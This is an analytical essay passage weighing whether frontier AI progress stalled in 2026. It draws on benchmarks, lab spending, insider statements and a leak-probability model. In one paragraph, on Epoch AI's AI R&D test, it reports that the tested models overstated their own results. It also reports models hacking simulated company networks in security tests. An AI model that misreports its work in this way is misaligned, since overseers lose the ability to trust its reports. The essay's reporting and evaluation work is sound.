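The same data contain the best statistical evidence for a stall just before the chief executives called for a slowdown. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 in June. No model in the data had beaten that by 1 September. The record had risen by less than one point in over four months, while the trend implied a rise of about five. Siegler's remark in August that the race seemed "sort of paused" fits these numbers well.

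Similar lulls had happened before. The record rose by only 0.3 points between early August and mid-November 2025, then jumped by almost 3 when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The 2026 lull was longer, but the best score was still just inside the range that Epoch AI's method would predict for the next record. The index also leaves out models that a company has built but not released. These matter most to the masking claim, because a company would know about a stall in its unreleased models before anyone else.

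METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

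These estimates are uncertain and cover one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the figure varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. But even 1.1 means slightly faster progress than before, so the whole range is inconsistent with a stall. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

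METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. A sceptic can fairly complain about this, but the redactions could conceal a stall only if METR had seen flat results and reported the opposite.

Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with a single jump, at the model called Mythos. Mowshowitz thinks this reading no longer works once the company's unreleased internal models are included, though neither reading includes a stall.

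All such graphs face a more basic objection. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same extra warmth. Without such a scale, nobody can properly establish that progress is exponential or that it has hit a wall. This is a good reason to be careful with statements such as "twice as fast". It weakens the evidence against a complete stall less, because a ranking is enough to show that this year's model can do things that last year's couldn't. But a stall can also mean little improvement, and judging what counts as little requires a unit that means something outside the test.

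### Hours of work

METR measures AI ability in hours of human work. It pays skilled people to complete a collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks, and records how long each one takes. It then fits a curve that predicts how likely an AI agent is to succeed at tasks of each length. The model's "time horizon" is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

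In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the full period it studied, and about every 131 days since 2023. It also warned that its collection had few tasks left that the newest models failed. By May it was calling measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Anyone who saw scores bunch up in that range could have concluded that progress had stalled, when the test had too few hard tasks left to measure it.

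METR added much longer tasks and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is about 17 times GPT-5's horizon of August 2025, though the comparison is rough because the tasks changed.

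Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the older results with a more flexible statistical model and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. That makes some early progress look faster than it was. But GPT-5 was already past that range, so the correction doesn't reduce the gains made since.

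Hours of work on a test are still not equivalent to hours of work in a job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human testers have as little background knowledge as a new employee. AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

### Paid work, proofs and networks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real jobs. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had done for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The agents get the same briefs as the freelancers, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

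This is the strongest single result against the first premise. The test uses work that somebody paid for, people rather than a program mark it, and it is far from saturated. In the same announcement, both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21 per cent, so the gain from these models to Fable 5.2 was as large as the gain over most of the preceding year. The models still fail on more than half of the projects.

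A small experiment suggests that newer models also help people more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is unusually easy to measure.

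Mathematics provides tests with no answer key for a model to memorise. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 per cent. By September 2026 the best models solved 94 per cent, as Benjamin Todd noted in an October review of AI forecasts. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark is nearly useless for detecting further progress, a limit that open problems don't have.

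In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief that solving a basic type of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that the proof came with a computer-checked version and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. The same month, OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate solutions to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof used a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

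Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender argued in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition that the summer's mathematical results were less new than they looked, and that the summer's hacks mostly revealed poor security. The October proofs show that the first criticism doesn't hold for the period after the summer. But such successes come from an unknown number of attempts, and they show what a model can do at its best, not how reliably it can do it.

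The UK AI Security Institute has repeatedly tested models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. No model had beaten even its small, weakly defended network until April 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both models had compromised the institute's hardest network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had never done so. The result shows a large gain within a few months, but it doesn't show that the models could break into a guarded company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models some extra starting access.

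### What the models still do badly

All these successes come from work that people can judge fairly quickly. Models have done much worse on work that is hard to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models probably do worse on such tasks because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, works best when a computer can check the answers automatically.

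Research has the same problem. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) described a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are not comparable.

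AI models also find it hard to judge research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. This is the clearest case of a measured ability that failed to improve, but the sample is small. A score of 60 per cent is about 55 right answers, while guessing would average 46, typically varying by about 5 either way, so the original score may have been partly luck.

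The best models can also fail at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, had tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI also uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with practice, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggle to.

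*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most general argument of this kind. Naam compared the horizons that forecasters derive from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, so a model predicted to manage 33 hours of work would manage about one hour at OpenAI. The gap was also widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If Naam is right, many forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong, but the models are still improving.

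### Whether the premise was ever true

The best candidate for a stall is the year after GPT-4 came out. The table covers three months in which people were either excited or disappointed. It gives the highest score on Epoch AI's index at the end of each month and the highest score a year later.

| Starting point | Best score then | Best score a year later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, March 2023 | 126.2 | 126.5 |
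| Reports of a wall, November 2024 | 136.6 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5's release, August 2025 | 150.0 | 162.5 |

For almost a year, no public model beat GPT-4, even though spending was rising. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 in February 2024, but by a margin far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. By the definition used here, this was a stall in the best released models, though not in the industry as a whole. GPT-4 had started about 3 points above the trend, and other developers spent the year catching up with it. Zitron would have had a decent case if he had made his "amber" remark in the spring of 2024, but he made it in December, months after the stall had ended.

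Nothing comparable has happened since. The lull in the summer of 2026 was too short to count as a stall, and METR's evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that progress continued. The first premise, that progress had stalled, was therefore almost certainly false of capabilities in general in September 2026, when the chief executives called for a slowdown.

A defender could make the narrower claim that models have stalled at judgement and that AGI requires it. It is plausible that AGI requires judgement, since choosing what to work on is a large part of most demanding jobs. But evidence of a stall has to cover change over time, and most of the results above are single measurements. They show that models are bad at judgement, not that they have stopped improving. TASTE has results from two dates, but they are three months apart and the sample is small. The Remote Labor Index also depends partly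 on taste, because a client can reject a drawing for being ugly, and its scores rose sixteenfold in about a year.

If better tests confirmed the narrow version, the companies would supposedly be hiding that their models had stopped improving at judgement while getting much better at software, mathematics and hacking. But Faisal reports that OpenAI has already acknowledged the weakness in its own data. Rapid progress in hacking without any progress in judgement would also be a genuine reason to want a slowdown.

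## Do the companies believe that progress has stalled?

The second premise is about what executives believe, so it could be true even though the first is almost certainly false. A chief executive sees unreleased models and failed training runs that outsiders don't, and might wrongly conclude from them that progress is ending. Outsiders can't directly observe what executives believe about progress, but executives act on those beliefs when they sign contracts for computing power, hire staff or use their models for the company's own work.

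### Spending and hiring

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Its spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. By August, a few weeks before the chief executives called for a slowdown, OpenAI had raised its forecast of spending on computing power by 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion, according to 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, a Chinese financial news article.

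Some of Anthropic's contracts are harder to change than a forecast. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a news feed for investors, counted $671.5 billion in signed contracts for Anthropic by mid-November. Anthropic can't cancel $441.7 billion of this unless a supplier fails to deliver or seriously breaks the terms. Some of these deals require it to pay even if it doesn't use the computers. A company that expected its models to stop improving would try hard to avoid such terms, because cheaper competitors would soon match its models and take its customers. Still, the suppliers may have insisted on them, and not every deal is so strict. For example, either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, with 90 days' notice.

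The biggest builders of data centres are also spending more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Amazon and Microsoft rent much of this capacity to others, so their spending mainly reflects what they expect to sell. Google's spending is better evidence of what a company believes about progress, because Google trains frontier models itself and its executives can see the results. It more than doubled its quarterly spending to $51.4 billion, which helped make its free cash flow negative, and in October it still expected spending to rise significantly in 2027.

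One good reply to this evidence is that the companies may be buying computers to serve customers rather than to train better models. A company whose models had stopped improving would still buy more computers if it had more customers than it could serve. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic scrambling to meet unexpected demand for Claude Code and Cowork. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply.

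The second reply is that companies overspend when they are afraid of being left behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Suppose new data centres cost $150 billion and will be worthless if models stop improving, but a company without them will lose $1,000 billion of business if models keep improving. The company should then build them if it thinks continued progress is more than 15 per cent likely. It could therefore spend heavily even if it thought a stall was probable.

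The spending is therefore weak evidence that executives expect rapid progress, but better evidence that they haven't privately ruled it out. In the example, a company that knew progress was over would save $150 billion by not building. However, a company that knew only that its own research had stalled might still buy computers in the hope of catching up with a competitor.

Hiring is weaker evidence of what the companies believe. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives a LinkedIn count of 10,473 for July 2026. That is very fast growth even if the count is rough, but many of the new staff may sell or support existing products.

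### Using their own models

In mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents put in 3.1 working days for every day its researchers worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the researchers worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing power a day at OpenAI's public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and a tenth of researchers were using more than $7,000 a day. Paying customers can't use the chips that these agents occupy, so OpenAI must think the agents are worth having.

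The agents' success rates are better evidence that the models are improving than heavy use is, since heavy use could just mean that researchers had been slow to adopt tools that already worked. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, on both short and long tasks. People still had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning to the agents. These are the company's own figures, and an AI program decided which tasks had succeeded. But a company inventing evidence of progress would have had little reason to publish the unflattering results.

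According to the same post, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. Researchers used the freed chips for other training and experiments, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments they thought worth running.

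In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it is relying on further progress. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company hiding a stall would also have to promise investors something, but this promise would be reckless because shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus.

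### What insiders say about speed

In *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results had given him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed until AI was improving itself. He thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. He also conceded that current methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure, which fits the weakness at judgement that outside tests have found.

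Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noticed a tension in Pachocki's essay. Pachocki's best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them as a defence against other AI, yet he also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. These views may be inconsistent, but they aren't a sign that progress has stalled, because in both he assumes that OpenAI could go faster if it chose to.

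A chief scientist who was hiding a stall might have written much the same essay, so it isn't enough on its own. Comments from more junior staff who signed the employees' petition in July are a little more useful. Mowshowitz collected several from OpenAI. Leo Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and argued that survival required a coordinated slowdown, since nobody would stop alone. That is a forecast rather than a report of results. Micah Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse. Geoff Penington's remark is the most revealing because it is about daily work. He used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now he half wished that they were harder to find.

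Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the slowdown he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind would be temporary and would leave progress "much faster than even today's rate". Someone who believed that progress had ended would be unlikely to ask for permission to slow it to a rate well above today's.

All these people still worked for the companies, and many probably owned shares in them. People who leave have less reason to protect their former employer. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. If Coxon had known that Anthropic's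 models had stopped improving, revealing it would have hurt the company far more than calling it reckless. But he had worked there for only a few months and may not have seen much.

*We Should Slow Down* is a blog post by an apparent insider who regretted having been on holiday when the petition was going round. The writer expected enormous progress in a very short time, but also worried that the two leading companies have to justify their valuations, and that a serious recession will follow if AI turns out to be less transformative than they think. This shows that a person can see the financial motive, support a slowdown and still believe that progress is fast.

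None of these insiders reports a stall. The best-known leak of disappointing results is still the one about OpenAI's Orion in November 2024. Altman posted at about the same time that "there is no wall", so a chief executive can express confidence in public while the company has bad news internally. But OpenAI didn't respond to the disappointing results by asking for a slowdown.

### Would someone have talked?

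A common objection to any story about a large secret is that someone would have given it away. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to put a number on this. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposes that each of N people who know a secret has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that they all keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen at random times. The chance that the secret comes out within t years is then

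1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated p from secrets that had been exposed. One was PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 after about six years. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency had known. This gives a p of about 4 in a million. The true figure is probably much higher, because far fewer people would have known about the programme, but Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured conspirators. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI, which he assumed 500 people knew about for six years, gives a p about 60 times as high.

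The table applies both figures to a stall that the companies have hidden for three years. The last row uses the combined LinkedIn headcount of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| People who know | Chance of exposure, p from PRISM | Chance of exposure, p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 94% |
| 26,259 | 26% | 95% |

About 1,000 people might see enough internal results to recognise a stall. With Grimes's preferred figure, they would very probably keep the secret, so the objection is weak. With the higher figure, the secret would be about as likely to come out as not. The choice between these figures affects the result much more than the rest of the mathematics does.

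The formula has also had problems. Critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked the paper's treatment of groups that shrink over time, and one asked how much of substance would remain without the error. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equation. The change doesn't affect the table, which assumes that the number of people stays the same. Oddly, the formula also never allows for more than one leak a year on average, however many people know. This affects the table slightly and is why the right-hand column barely rises between 10,000 and 26,259 people.

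AI companies also seem to leak much faster than spy agencies. The bad news about Orion reached the press about two months after OpenAI finished the first round of training. If such a secret has an even chance of leaking every two months, a stall that insiders had known about for six months would have a seven in eight chance of having leaked. This is a crude estimate from one case, and probably too high, because nobody can count the disappointments that stayed secret. Even so, if the masking claim is true, it is mildly surprising that there has been no comparable leak about 2026.

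A better objection is that outsiders can discover a secret even if no insider reveals it. For about six years, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and the fraud came to light after university researchers drove some of the cars with measuring equipment on board. Grimes left this kind of discovery out of the formula and noted that outside checks would make exposure more likely. Users, competitors and independent testers can check AI models in a similar way, and customers would notice if a new model was no better than the old one.

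These checks take longer to reach unreleased models. METR's staff did see internal evidence at Anthropic, but only from August to October. On 8 September, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had found a proof of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. So four days before Amodei called for a slowdown, OpenAI's executives had a very good reason to think that their models were still improving.

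### Is it a conspiracy theory?

People often use the term "conspiracy theory" to dismiss an idea, but Grimes borrows a more neutral definition, in which a conspiracy theory explains an event as the scheming of powerful people who try to conceal their role. The masking claim fits this definition only loosely, because the chief executives call for regulation in public and would be hiding only their reason. If the labs had no agreement with each other, each would also be keeping its own secret rather than taking part in one large conspiracy.

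Even if the label fits, philosophers disagree about how much it matters. In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley argued that no single feature allows us to reject conspiracy theories in advance, because some conspiracies, such as Watergate, are real. He thought that we can recognize the bad ones over time, because when the expected evidence fails to appear, believers have to suppose that more and more people are lying or deceived. Eventually they have to distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to believe anything.

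Charles Pigden defended conspiracy theories more firmly in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong With Conspiracy Theories?* (1995). He pointed out that history is full of plots, some of them successful, so a general policy of disbelieving in them would be foolish. *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), by M R. X. Dentith, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that we should judge each theory on its own evidence.

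Pigden and Dentith seem right that calling a claim a conspiracy theory doesn't disprove it. Companies sometimes hide the failure of their technology. Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised hundreds of millions of dollars while concealing that its machines didn't work as it claimed. Someone who suspected this in 2014 had a true conspiracy theory. But Theranos could keep outsiders away from its machines, whereas anyone can pay to try Claude or ChatGPT.

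Keeley's warning about growing distrust is a bigger problem for the masking claim. In August 2026, during the lull in record scores, a believer had to distrust only a few executives. By December, anyone who believed that the whole industry had stalled also had to explain away METR's findings at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests and computer-checked proofs. A believer could avoid most of this by accusing only one company that outsiders know less about. xAI is the obvious candidate, since Mowshowitz noticed that its staff were conspicuously missing from the petition, and there is less evidence about what Musk and his researchers privately think of their progress.

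### Self-deception

The masking claim could be true without anyone keeping a secret if the executives are deceiving themselves. The philosopher Alfred Mele argued in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) that people usually do this without both knowing the truth and believing the lie. They want something to be true, so they notice the evidence for it, find faults in the evidence against it and stop looking once they have the answer they want.

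After a disappointing training run, an AI executive could blame a software bug and order another run, while starting to find merit in arguments for slowing down that had seemed naive when the company was about to overtake a competitor. The executive would never think "we have stalled and must hide it", so there would be no plan to hide the stall for an employee to leak. Continued spending wouldn't count against this version of the claim either, because the executive would still expect the next run to work.

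The accusation is much harder to refute if it says only that executives have avoided concluding that progress has stalled, but this gives up most of the second premise. Someone who has avoided that conclusion doesn't know that progress has stalled, and so can't be hiding it on purpose. That leaves the weak version of the claim, in which bad results make caution more attractive, and even this version requires some bad results. For it to apply at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most evidence, executives would have had to be discouraged by models that were proving famous theorems and improving faster than before.

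Self-deception could also work the other way. Executives with fortunes in company shares have a strong motive to believe that progress is fast, and might overlook signs of a stall. Their warnings about the speed of progress would then be sincere but mistaken.

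## Would admitting a stall cost the companies enough to hide it?

Companies often admit to disappointing products, and most survive. A company would have reason to hide a stall only if much of its value depended on progress it had promised and hiding the stall seemed less dangerous than admitting it.

### What the executives promised

The heads of the four frontier developers have made many predictions with dates attached. In the table, the words in quotation marks are their own and the rest are paraphrases. Amodei's two January 2026 predictions come from Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026). Musk's October 2025 prediction comes from *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), a review of such claims by the anonymous blog Intelligibberish.

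| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What had arrived by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than the smartest human", "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Models that beat experts at some tasks and failed at ordinary office work | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | No firm date | The same | Too vague to judge |
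| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | December 2025 | Agents that did real programming work, with little effect on the wider economy | Too vague to judge |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Largely true at Anthropic, but not elsewhere | Missed |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AI will start moving towards AGI "over the next five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Large gains in mathematics and software | Not yet due |
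| Anthropic, March 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Agents that could finish about a week's work alone, but had poor judgement | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | December 2026 | Proofs of famous conjectures | Met |
| Altman, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | OpenAI said on 6 September that it had one | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
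| Altman, October 2025 | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Agents that still needed people to plan the research | Not yet due |
| Musk, October 2025 | A 10 per cent chance that xAI's Grok 5 would be AGI | No firm date | No generally accepted AGI | Too vague to judge |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI as capable as all humans within two years | January 2028 | Nothing that general | Not yet due |
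| Amodei, January 2026 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone in one to five years | January 2031 | No large effect on employment | Not yet due |

Only four of the twelve predictions were both due and clear enough to judge, and two of those came true. OpenAI decided for itself that it had built a research intern, and there is no agreed test for one. The proofs are firmer evidence, because mathematicians can check them.

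Amodei's missed prediction about code is the most informative. Kahn gives the deadline as six to nine months rather than three to six, but Amodei missed it either way. In January 2026, AI was writing about 20 to 40 per cent of the code at most businesses other than Anthropic. That was far below the 90 per cent he had predicted, but it had grown very fast, from almost nothing three years earlier.

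Musk's record looks worse. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that he has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years, postponing the date each January, and calls the executives' forecasts marketing. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is Wall Street slang for promoting your own investments. In *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, Heffernan (2026) thinks he is now doing that. A stall would cause predicted dates to keep slipping, but so would an executive's constant over-optimism, however fast the technology improved.

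Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were openly talking as if AGI, the industry's largest promise, had already arrived. By OpenAI's definition this was premature, since the best model still failed more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index two months later.

### Late, but not stopped

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were almost the only people who expected too much, and only by a little. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

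AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. By one estimate that he cites, events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as described in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered absurdly fast.

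Todd chose which forecasts to score and made some of them, so another review is a useful check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For example, forecasters expected the best score on FrontierMath to reach 40 per cent, and it reached 40.7. Their one large mistake was to underestimate the result on a hacking benchmark by 20 percentage points. "Almost everyone underestimated it" may therefore be too strong, but Epoch AI's review gives no sign that progress fell far short of expectations.

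The executives' predictions came true late. They wouldn't have come true at all if capabilities had stalled. When something promised in six months takes as long as 18, progress is slower than promised but still at least a third of the promised speed.

Todd's rule comes from short forecasts, but investors have put in money on the basis of long ones. If Amodei's two years also turned out to be six, AI as capable as all humans would arrive in January 2032 instead of January 2028. An investor who wants a return of 15 per cent a year would pay only 57 per cent as much today for profits that come four years late (1/1.15⁴ ≈ 0.57). So a company might want to hide even a delay, and outsiders could easily mistake this for hiding a stall.

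### What a stall would cost

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a record sale of $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reported that the shares closed at just over $97, which would make the company worth about $1.7 trillion.

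Anthropic's current business can account for only a small part of its valuation. Mowshowitz reported that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which is about $67 billion a year. Suppose that revenue never changed and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, which is more than it has managed so far. Investors who wanted a return of 8 per cent a year would pay $210 billion for those profits, an eighth of the actual valuation. The other seven-eighths depends on growth. A stall wouldn't wipe out all of that growth, because the company could still sell existing models to more customers, but competitors would catch up with those models and push prices down.

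Anthropic's current operations are healthier than its headline losses suggest. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes it had issued to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. At least in Anthropic's case, this is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's view that AI companies lose money on every new customer.

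Anthropic's contracts are a bigger danger. It has agreed to buy $441.7 billion of computing power and can't cancel. That is more than six years of its present revenue, so it has to keep growing to pay the bill. Other companies have borrowed on the assumption that Anthropic will keep growing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company that bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and owes about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion.

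OpenAI looks more exposed than Anthropic. 锦缎's *阿莫迪的响指* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September calls, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.9 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion, and its promised spending on computing power at about $600 billion. In *Anthropic* (2026), a note by its investment analysts, PitchBook expected any negative disclosure in either company's prospectus to affect the other's valuation immediately.

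There was some bad news in the summer. The next table uses figures that 锦缎 collected from Bloomberg, Reuters and other outlets. Annualized revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its latest rate.

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Growth since the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | – |
| March | $19 billion | 36% |
| April | $30 billion | 58% |
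| May | $47 billion | 57% |
| June | $60 billion | 28% |
| July | $65 billion | 8% |

Firms that track AI spending had expected $70 billion to $80 billion by then. Banks and investors were hoping for $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year, but growth of 8 per cent a month would have produced only about $95 billion. Growth stayed slow after July. Mowshowitz reports that revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second.

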